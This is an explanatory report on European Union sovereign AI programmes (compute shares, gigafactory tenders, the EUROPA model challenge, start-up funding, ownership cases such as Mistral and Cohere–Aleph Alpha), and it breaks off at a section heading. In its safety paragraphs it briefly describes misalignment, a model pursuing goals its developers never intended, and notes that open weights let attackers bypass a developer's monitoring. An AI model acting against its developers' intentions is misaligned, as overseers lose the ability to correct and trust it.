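# Sovereign AI capability programmes in the European Union and AI safety

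## What sovereign AI means and how far Europe depends on others

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state, or a bloc of states, can keep using and controlling without another state's permission. The European Union and its member governments are spending public money on computing centres, competitions to build models and new companies so that Europe can train or run advanced AI itself. The same EU institutions also regulate the most capable AI models, and in September 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a slowdown in their development. People use "sovereignty" to mean several different things, and whether these capability programmes make AI more or less dangerous depends partly on which kind they provide.

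The idea of sovereign AI comes from digital sovereignty, an older and looser term. Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, traces that term to the late 1990s and notes that it gained weight after the Snowden disclosures of 2013, which increased European worries about American dominance of the internet. In February 2020 the Commission included "technological sovereignty" in its digital strategy, by which it meant that Europe should develop its own key capacities, depend less on others and set its own rules. Sarkar also collected cases of European public bodies dropping a dominant software supplier. Until about 2020 most of them cited cost or fear of lock-in, but since then most have cited sovereignty. The definition is still unsettled, according to a 2024 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, cited in Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. For AI in particular,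 Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) lists four goals of governments from South Korea to the United Arab Emirates: local companies with powerful models, local infrastructure, control of data, and systems that fit national priorities. A country can achieve some of these goals without the others.

### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer collects a very large amount of text, computer code and images and trains a neural network to predict pieces of it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer then trains the network further, on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers, so that it can answer questions, write software or carry out long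 jobs on a computer.

Developing AI requires chips, energy, data and researchers. The chips are specialised processors, mostly designed in the United States. They provide compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Engineers measure a model's training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year, training data 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. A developer that fails to improve in even one of these areas quickly falls behind.

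Mistral Large 4, which the French developer Mistral launched in October 2026, has about a trillion weights and uses some 50 billion of them on any given piece of text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, with data in more than 160 languages, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. That cluster is small compared with the EU's planned gigafactories, computing centres for training very large models, which would each hold the equivalent of at least 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to the think tank interface.

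Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and alter them. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Compressed versions of Mistral Large 4 fit on four to eight of Nvidia's newer chips, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Open weights are not the same as open source. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, criticised Mistral for releasing the weights of its previous large model but withholding the training data. Outsiders need that data to evaluate a model properly or test whether it complies with the law.

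AI safety work tries to prevent severe harm from such models. Some of it addresses misuse, such as using a model to break into computer systems or design a biological weapon. Other work addresses misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it. Negele and colleagues list both among the risks of more advanced systems, along with a dangerous concentration of power, and note that AI has already enabled largely autonomous cyberattacks. Developers respond by testing models before release, training them to refuse some requests, monitoring how people use them and protecting the weights from theft.

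Several of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. During the preview of Large 4, Mistral monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests on its own service. Its co-founder Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net that the open-weight version would give customers a model they own and can use without limit. This would give a hospital or ministry more independence, but it would also let an attacker run the model without Mistral's monitoring and blocking.

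### The EU bodies that matter

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, runs programmes and enforces some of the rules. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and also promotes European AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on most proposed laws together. The EU and participating states own and run public supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. Defence, intelligence and much of critical infrastructure remain national matters, and Negele and colleagues found no clear mechanism for joint action on AI in these areas.

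The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, deals with safety and people's rights. It does not cover sovereignty, as the European Commission pointed out in June 2026 when it proposed a separate law to do so, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). That proposal is still before Parliament and the Council.

### Europe's position in late 2026

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025, according to the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's future with AI. The forecast is based on a database of known and announced data centres, measured by electrical power. It projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, whereas the whole world had around 30 gigawatts at the start of that year. Assuming companies build most of what they have announced, it projects that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to slightly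 above 5% by 2031.

Counts of chips give a similar ratio. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) for the research organisation RAND, estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States, or about one for every eleven. An earlier count, in *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), gave the United States 1,079,000 in October 2025, China 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together 79,000. The ratios are more reliable than the totals, which probably cover little beyond large, publicly known clusters. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so 1.4 million of them would need only about 2 gigawatts, a small part of the American capacity that Europe 2031's figures imply.

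Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and the United States to have at least 19.4 million. A ratio of one to six would be a real gain for Europe, but it may be too favourable because the European figure includes plans that are only likely and the American figure is a minimum.

These statistics make the EU's position look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, "Europe" in Europe 2031's data includes Norway and the United Kingdom, which are not EU members, and much of today's capacity is in the Nordic countries. Second, the figures count machines by location, and many of those machines have foreign owners. The research group Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Foreign companies also dominate the EU market for cloud computing,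 the renting of remote machines. The European Commission reports that EU providers' share of this market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold over 70%.

Europe also has less money for AI. Negele and colleagues found that EU start-ups attract 6% of global venture funding for AI. The only estimate of total investment is a rough one from an opinion column, Brussels Signal's *Europe’s unbreakable dependency on American AI*, which puts Europe's yearly spending at between 10 and 15% of the American level. The column compares this with the roughly $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Energy also costs far more in Europe than in the United States, and better-funded American firms hire away much of Europe's best research talent.

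According to Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests into one scale, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. *The AI race* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) counts 40 foundation models from the United States, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. The count must be incomplete, because Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page lists 11 available models from that company alone. The number of models is also a poor measure of their quality.

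Mistral Large 4 is the better guide. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked the preview as the best model from outside the United States and China. It scored 38 on the firm's general index, behind at least five Chinese open-weight models, the best of which scored 46. (The preview now scores 25 and the finished model 26, so the firm has evidently changed the scale.) It did much better in one cybersecurity test, where its 82% was the highest score in the comparison, though some American models scored near zero because they refused the task.

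Europe's lag is harder to estimate in months. Negele and colleagues put European models six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of any origin have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average in 2026. Large 4 trails several of those open models, so Europe's gap is very probably longer than four months. Nothing in the October results suggests that it has fallen below six months.

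### Four degrees of sovereignty

Dependence on this scale can mean several things, and four degrees of sovereignty separate them.

Secured access is a legal or political right to keep using a model that someone else controls. An ordinary subscription does not qualify, because the provider or its government can end it. A treaty commitment would qualify, as would enough leverage to deter the other side from cutting off access. Secured access to a foreign frontier model is called guaranteed access.

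To control where and how a model runs, Europeans need a copy of its weights on machines that they operate and that no foreign company or government can switch off remotely. Whoever has this control can keep running the model if its maker turns hostile or goes bankrupt. They can also retrain it, keep their data to themselves and choose which safeguards to apply.

Ownership of the developer means that people or institutions in the EU hold a controlling share of its votes. They decide what the company trains next, how thoroughly it tests the model and whether it publishes the weights. Ownership matters more for safety than where the servers are, because most protective work happens before a model reaches its users.

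Supply-chain independence is the most demanding form of AI sovereignty. It means that no outside state can block the development of the next model by withholding chips, chipmaking machines, software, energy or capital.

Having one degree of sovereignty does not imply having another. For example, a European-owned developer that rents American servers lacks control, while a ministry that has downloaded a foreign model has control but not ownership. The downloaded copy secures access only to today's model, which newer models will soon surpass. Whether there will be a successor depends on ownership and supply-chain independence.

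The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office's group of outside experts used a different definition. They want the EU to be able to "access, select, control, and benefit from" frontier models. "Access" matches secured access, provided that it is meant to survive a political dispute, and "control" matches control over running. "Select" has no counterpart among the four degrees. It means having several suppliers to choose from, which makes Europe less dependent on each one without giving it a supplier of its own. "Benefit" is an economic aim, which a country could achieve by using foreign AI widely or miss even if it owned a developer. None of the four verbs requires a European owner or European chips, but the experts also recommended building frontier capabilities in Europe and called models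 short of the frontier an imperfect substitute.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* goes further in this direction. It argues that states have to negotiate sovereignty and cannot achieve it through isolation. One goal of these negotiations is predictable access to frontier systems. On that view, the last two degrees are mostly a poor trade-off for a mid-sized power.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would grade the cloud services that public authorities buy into four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects these levels to be one of the main disputes between Parliament and Council. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises them: infrastructure located in the EU at level 1, demonstrated independence from third countries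 at level 2, EU ownership, control and personnel at level 3, and full control of the supply chain at level 4. The levels apply to the cloud service and not to the developer of the model running on it, so a level 3 cloud could serve a Chinese model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) avoids confusing the two by treating sovereignty over infrastructure, data, models and applications separately.

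### Four hard cases

| Case | Secured access | Control over running | Ownership of developer | Independent supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model in a European data centre | No, unless a binding guarantee backs it | No | No | No |
| Chinese open-weight model on a European supercomputer | For the downloaded version only | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral on Nvidia chips | Yes | Yes, on its own or the customer's machines | Yes, as far as the public record shows | No |
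| Aleph Alpha inside Cohere | Not established | Yes, on a European cloud or the customer's machines | No, but Germany is to get special rights | No |

An American company that serves its model from Frankfurt or Paris offers shorter delays and perhaps easier compliance with data protection law, but it keeps the weights and remains subject to American law. The Commission's proposal warns of foreign laws that compel companies to hand over data held in Europe, and of decisions abroad that interrupt a service. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government pushed the developer Anthropic to block its most capable models for all foreign nationals. A restriction based on nationality is just as effective when the server is in Europe. A bill that the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would also let the Commerce Department require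 licences for remote access to American technology, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026).

Data centres on European soil may still have some political value. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. But this argument depends on ownership, so a data centre that belongs to an American company supports it only weakly. If the American developer instead hands over a model's weights for use on a machine that the customer alone runs, the customer has control for as long as that version is worth using.

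A Chinese open-weight model on a EuroHPC machine is almost the reverse. Once the operators have downloaded the weights, nobody in China can switch the model off or see what users type into it. The operators can retrain it and add safeguards. They cannot look up how it came to behave as it does unless the developer has also published the training data. Running the model in Europe does not remove any bias or hidden behaviour that it acquired in training. Europe also has no say over the next version. The developer may stop publishing weights, or the Chinese government may stop it from doing so, and the European copy would then fall further behind with every release elsewhere.

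Mistral comes closest to what most people mean by a European champion. It trained Large 4 in its own European data centres and offers a European service that it runs independently of other digital providers. Its founders set it up in Paris, and Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* reports that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led its $2 billion funding round. Leading a round does not necessarily give ASML control, so whether Mistral counts as European-owned also depends on where it is based and who manages it.

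Chips are Europe's weak point. Mistral borrowed $830 million against 13,800 Nvidia processors for a new data centre near Paris, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. If the United States stopped chip exports to Europe, those processors would still work, and Mistral could keep serving and improving its existing models, but it would struggle to train much larger ones. China's experience suggests that developing a substitute would take many years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. The United States is not fully independent either, because the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only ASML makes. No country has full supply-chain independence, so the concept is useful mainly for measuring how far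 each country is from it.

Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, was for some years Germany's best-known AI developer. It raised over $500 million in 2023 from the retail company Schwarz Group, Bosch's venture arm and others, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. On 24 April 2026 it announced a plan to combine with Cohere, a larger developer from Toronto. Under the plan, Schwarz Group would put €500 million into Cohere's next funding round, and the merged company would offer its models on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service (Schwarz Digits, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, 2026). Some accounts treated the acquisition as complete in April, but the companies signed a binding agreement only on 16 September. The deal then still needed final regulatory approvals and was expected to close later in the year (Cohere, 2026).

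The deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha is formally a business combination, but dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* calls it a de facto takeover, and the terms support that description. The company will operate under Cohere's name, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha brings about 200 of the more than 1,000 employees, and two of its leaders become chief operating officer and chief research officer.

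The German government is trying to recover some influence. In late November it confirmed that it would take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, with extensive special rights, and that it was considering a larger one. According to a ministry spokesman cited in *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, the company undertakes, among other things, to keep jobs, research and investment in Germany. The same report puts Canada's contribution to the latest funding round at about a billion euros. The published commitments protect Germany as a place of business, but they do not include a promise to keep supplying models in a crisis or a German veto over what the company trains and releases. The unpublished terms may go further.

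On the strict definition, Aleph Alpha loses European ownership when the deal closes, and Canada becomes a state whose permission could matter. US permission might matter too, since Cohere also lists San Francisco among its headquarters and has Nvidia, AMD and Oracle as investors. Customers who run the models on STACKIT or on their own isolated machines keep control of the versions they hold. It is not yet clear whether Cohere could still qualify for the more sensitive public contracts in Europe. The draft Cloud and AI Development Act reserves level 3 in principle for services under EU ownership and control, but it would let the Commission identify eligible outsiders, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Canada, as a close ally, would be an obvious candidate.

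## What the European programmes provide

Once Aleph Alpha joins Cohere, Mistral will be the only leading AI developer still under European ownership. European governments want more such developers, so they are paying for shared computers, running competitions to build models and funding new companies. The table shows where these efforts stood in early December 2026.

| Programme | Money | Stage | Main purpose |
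|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | €2.6 billion | Some of the 19 sites running, others under construction | Research and adoption by smaller firms |
| Gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money, of which about €1 billion from the EU is firm | Bidding open, no site chosen | Frontier training and commercial use |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year | Winner chosen in June 2026 | An open model in 24 languages |
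| Next Frontier AI | €125 million | Ten teams due to start in July 2026 | New companies with new methods |

### Shared computers

An AI Factory is a public supercomputing centre equipped for AI, with staff who help outsiders use it. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides for prospective bidders, reports 19 in 16 countries, plus 13 smaller "antennas". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, told reporters in Lisbon in November that some were running and others were still under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

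These centres mostly support AI adoption. EuroHPC JU (2026) offers small firms and start-ups free, tailored support and allocates time on its supercomputers to scientists, public bodies and companies. Only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI when the European Commission published its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025.

The gigafactories are the more ambitious part. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025 and promised to mobilise €20 billion. An informal call that summer drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*. The plan was once for five sites, but the tender EuroHPC opened on 30 July 2026 is for up to seven. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) has "at least 7" in one place, but its breakdown of the tender gives a maximum of seven, with four medium sites and three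 large. Only the large sites must have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million | Up to €1 billion |
| EU money, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

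The opening figures come from EuroHPC's preliminary June slides. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) confirms the full-size figures from the final call. At full size, the seven sites would hold about five times as many chips as Andersson Lipcsey and Negele counted in all of Europe at the start of 2026, but less than a fifth of the 3.2 million projected for Europe by 2030 in the same study. Private data centres would therefore supply most of the growth.

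National governments are to match the EU's €5 billion, bringing the public total to €10 billion. The EU has secured only €1 billion of its share. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have not yet agreed. Eighteen governments have pledged about €3 billion in total and nine have pledged nothing, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for a contribution. The pledges are enough to match the first phase, but would fall about €2 billion short if all seven sites grew to full size.

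Industry has to fund the rest. Officials put the public share at no more than 35% of the investment, but EuroHPC's slides define it as up to a third of spending on computing equipment. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that the public share excludes buildings, network connections, software, staff and electricity, so it will be a smaller fraction of the full cost. EuroHPC and the participating states will buy computing time from each site, but they start paying only after they have accepted the finished first phase. A company must therefore raise the construction money itself on the basis of expected public orders, and the later orders depend on a budget that has not been passed.

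This helps to explain why no one has started building. EuroHPC had received no bids by 22 October and moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). On 5 November it gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November it extended the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and hoped that projects would start within about a year.

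EuroHPC still plans to choose winners in early 2027, which leaves little time to assess the February bids. Each winner then has up to 18 months to open its first phase, and expansion can take another 12. If everything goes to plan, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028 and reach full size around the end of 2029. That may be optimistic, since Polish Data Center Association figures reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* show that a data centre in Poland takes about 49 months on average from start to finish, including roughly 25 for permits, appeals and official consultations. Some governments are trying to shorten the wait. Portugal's has already guaranteed its candidate site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, which would be ample for 100,000 H100s.

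Demand is a bigger doubt than permits. Industry experts told the news site Reporter, as summarised by Fakti.bg, that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and running models, because they put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running. An American developer such as OpenAI can fill a data centre by itself, but Europe has only Mistral, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose* points out. The paper recommends designing the sites for many smaller clients, with expert help and ready-made software. That would probably make the sites easier to fill, but it would turn them into larger AI Factories and leave fewer chips for any single frontier training run.

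Potential bidders share these doubts. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reports that Deutsche Telekom would take part only if government and industry guaranteed demand. Schwarz Group had become less interested because the tender was long and complex, and it was building its own data centre south of Berlin without waiting for EU subsidies. Telefónica, which leads the Spanish consortium, was considering a stake of only 10 to 15% in its joint venture.

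The tender requires each site to be in a member state and an EU-owned and EU-controlled organisation to coordinate the project. Bidders need average yearly turnover above €200 million and experience of building and running an AI data centre. But a consortium may sign up a large foreign cloud company as its main customer, which would keep operational autonomy over the capacity it uses. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure American chips. In its slides, EuroHPC encourages bidders to consider European processors where these are competitive, particularly in the second phase. A gigafactory would therefore give European users control over running their models but do little for supply-chain independence.

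On safety, the June slides give more detail on who may use a site than on what users may train there. Users must come from approved countries, and access for anyone in a high-risk country needs EuroHPC's prior consent. The award criteria cover cybersecurity and "trustworthiness" as part of service quality. Bids also earn credit for the number of chips and low prices, but get no separate credit for helping customers test dangerous capabilities. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform promises that AI developed at the sites will follow EU standards on safety and security, but does not explain how operators would check this.

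### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge and EUROPA

In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened a competition for a single project to train a large European model. The model had to be equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, or weights, and outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). A private company under EU control had to lead the bid. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in every official EU language, and they had to publish the finished model's weights and architecture. The prize is computing time and technical support.

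Applications closed in April. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, formerly iGenius, is a Milan company that sells AI to heavily regulated industries. Virkkunen said the project would show that Europe "can match the best" (Pala, 2026).

The competition's terms fit a more modest goal. Covering all 24 official languages helps public services and speakers of Maltese or Estonian, whom commercial developers have less reason to serve, but it does not make a model better at research or programming. The size requirement is also a weak test of a model's ability, which depends much more on how much computation and good data go into training it. Mistral Large 4 is already two and a half times the minimum size, yet it trails several Chinese models.

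### How much compute EUROPA gets

The Commission's announcements give the award as a percentage, which may come from one or more of EuroHPC's AI-optimised supercomputers. They do not give the number or type of chips, so both the fleet's size and EUROPA's share of it have to be estimated, in H100-equivalents.

EUROPA's 2.5% share of EuroHPC's computing capacity is, at a reasonable guess, about 1,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes a total of around 40,000, since most of the 12 supercomputers EuroHPC has bought are older or much smaller than JUPITER, the German machine that is Europe's largest. Rzeczpospolita describes the minimum for a full-size medium gigafactory, 75,000 H100-equivalents, as at least three times JUPITER, so JUPITER has roughly 25,000. If EuroHPC had only JUPITER, EUROPA's share would be 625. If EuroHPC owned all 123,000 H100-equivalents that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele counted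 in Europe, including private clusters, it would be about 3,100.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on paper, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4×10^14. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds. The training compute is then

1,000 chips × 4×10^14 operations per second × 3.15×10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3×10^25 FLOP.

| Assumed EuroHPC fleet (H100-equivalents) | EUROPA's 2.5% | Training compute in one year |
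|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 625 chips | 0.8×10^25 FLOP |
| 40,000 | 1,000 chips | 1.3×10^25 FLOP |
| 123,000 | about 3,100 chips | 3.9×10^25 FLOP |

The range straddles 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The true figure could be lower than the figures in the table, because the award is for "up to" 2.5% and developers use part of any allocation on trial runs and failed attempts.

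This much computing power is enough to train a serious model. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model like Mistral Large 4, which uses 50 billion weights at a time, could therefore be trained on about 42 trillion tokens. If EUROPA's model used all 400 billion weights for every token, it could be trained on only about 5 trillion. This is a good reason for the Commission's preference for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

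EUROPA's compute is far from enough for a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 5×10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The central estimate for EUROPA is below the GPT-4 figure and about a fortieth of the Grok 4 figure. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 use around 5×10^27 FLOP, some 400 times the EUROPA estimate. This figure is an extrapolation, since leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Better training methods will help EUROPA, because a developer starting today gets much more out of each operation than OpenAI did for GPT-4, but its competitors can use most of the same methods on far more chips.

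Mistral has more compute than the EU's prize-winner, and paid for it with private money. Even if the 3,800 Nvidia chips it used to train Large 4 were no faster than H100s, they could do EUROPA's year of work in a little over three months. The 13,800 processors for its data centre near Paris could do it in under four weeks. Mistral borrowed $830 million for those processors, nearly as much as all the firm EU money for seven gigafactories. It has also discussed joining a €10 billion French gigafactory project, according to The Next Web, so public and private compute may eventually overlap.

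Once finished, a large gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could match EUROPA's whole allocation in about four days. If the whole site were used for a single training run for three months, the run could reach about 3×10^26 FLOP. That is still less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the run would come more than four years after Grok 4.

EUROPA is nonetheless a step up from the EU's previous competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge. Cineca's *Large AI Grand Challenge* describes prizes of €250,000 and 2 million processor hours on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. By comparison, a thousand chips for a year come to nearly 9 million hours, and the hardware would be faster if EUROPA uses JUPITER. The Commission is also supporting a single winner, whereas the earlier contest divided €1 million among up to four.

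### Building new companies

SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, is backing new methods. In *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025), it announced the Next Frontier AI Challenge, a €125 million competition to create up to three European frontier developers. It planned to fund ten teams from July 2026 and give them 24 months of computing power, technical support and help with building a company. It opened an early application round in the winter and the main one in May. The winners are due to emerge in autumn 2028.

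The agency wants the teams to develop new kinds of model, systems that act on their own, and cheaper ways to train, rather than copy today's large language models. A small team could matter a great deal if the next big advance comes from such an idea. Divided evenly, €125 million gives each team €12.5 million over two years, including compute, which is a tiny budget if the advance comes mainly from more computation.

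SPRIND recognises that its winners would need much more, and says each should be in a position to raise €1 billion. The programme's budget does not include this money, which SPRIND hopes private investors will supply later. Even €1 billion is much less than the largest American companies spend on infrastructure in a year. This programme is aimed more directly at the frontier than any other European programme, but it has the least money per participant.

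### The Frontier AI Initiative

The Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in its Apply AI Strategy. So far it is mainly a way to coordinate other bodies' work. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists the initiative's activities as convening experts, coordinating research investment, linking developers to public supercomputers and aligning approaches to safety and evaluation. The Grand Challenge belongs to the same strategy and has its own compute budget.

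The clearest product of the Initiative itself is an Expert Forum, which first met in April 2026. Its members come from AI developers, industry, investment, universities, think tanks and governments. In July, the AI Office published the views of more than 100 of them. They thought the next one to two years could decide whether Europe reaches a position of strength, and they named computing infrastructure and the energy to run it as the most urgent priorities.

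Most of their advice concerned conditions for private companies, since private money drives frontier development. According to the European Commission's summary, they wanted more capital for growing firms, clearer law on using copyrighted and personal data for training, and better ways to attract and keep researchers. Some also wanted governments to back a few risky projects in fields where Europe might lead, including alternatives to current methods.

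The experts gave equal attention to getting access to other countries' models. They advised the EU to identify its leverage, such as its market size, its regulation and its strong positions in parts of the supply chain, and to plan how to use it. They also recommended joining with trusted partners that face the same problem. The Commission's summary contains a good deal about security and competitiveness but makes no recommendation on testing or controlling the models Europe would build. However, the OECD's entry presents safety testing as part of the Initiative.

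The AI Office has promised to rank the recommendations and work with others to carry them out. The report is not official Commission policy and came with no new money. Two of its recommendations, for compute and growth capital, correspond to measures that the Commission was already pursuing or has since proposed.

### The sovereignty package and Snabe's blueprint

In June 2026 the Commission presented a technology sovereignty package covering semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software (Aldane, *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource*). It includes the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, according to Stan's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (2026).

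The Commission hopes that the Cloud and AI Development Act, besides grading cloud services, will help triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, or by 17 to 25% a year. The target covers data centres of every kind, most of which cannot train large models, so meeting it would not by itself bring Europe closer to the frontier. The Act would affect AI developers more through public contracts, if authorities have to favour European suppliers for sensitive work.

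The same month, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering group Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He delivered a blueprint on 30 November, four months early because the technology was moving fast. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports his warning that Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed up adoption. The blueprint proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the coming year. Six call for more use of AI in health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. The other four concern models, governance, energy and compute, and semiconductors.

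This is largely an adoption strategy. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that Snabe wants the EU to invest in specialised models trained on data that European manufacturers own, rather than compete at any cost with the expensive frontier models of the United States and China. He argues that such models cost less and are worth more, because nobody else has the data. He may well be right for a machine-tool maker, but the July experts doubted that weaker models could replace frontier ones. A specialised model would also do little to stop an attacker who uses a frontier model to find flaws in software, or to help a scientist who needs the best general reasoning available.

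In the blueprint's boldest target, Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's compute to rise from less than 5% to 15% by 2030. Europe 2031 projects that it will peak at 8%. The projections from Andersson Lipcsey and Negele are more favourable, but they give Europe only 14% of the combined European and American total. Its share of the world total would be lower, because that also includes China, the Gulf states and the rest of Asia. All seven gigafactories at full size would contribute less than 3% of the European and American total, so reaching 15% of the world total would take several more programmes of that size or a very large increase in private building.

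The Commission has not adopted the blueprint. A public consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and von der Leyen has promised to review progress in March. One possible source of money is the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which is meant to reduce Europe's shortage of technology investment. The Commission proposed the fund as part of its planned Quantum Act the week before the blueprint appeared, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI*.

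## The case for European models: foreign access can be withdrawn

When Snabe presented his blueprint on 30 November 2026, von der Leyen gave the main argument for European models. If Europe has to rely on foreign AI, she said, "our progress will be at the mercy of others", who will decide what Europeans can use. According to Yeni Şafak, she also called access to the most advanced models "a question of geopolitical power". She wants Europe to have these models even though she called in September for pacing their development (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

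Her warning condenses an argument with four premises:

1. Frontier AI is becoming a vital input to Europe's economy and security.
2. Europe gets it from abroad.
3. Foreign governments or companies can cut it off.
4. A bloc should not depend on a vital input that others can cut off.

If all four are true, Europe should reduce its dependence. But it should build a frontier model only if it can build a good enough one, at a cost the Commission puts in the hundreds of billions of euros, and if the other ways of reducing the dependence are worse.

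### How much Europe needs frontier AI

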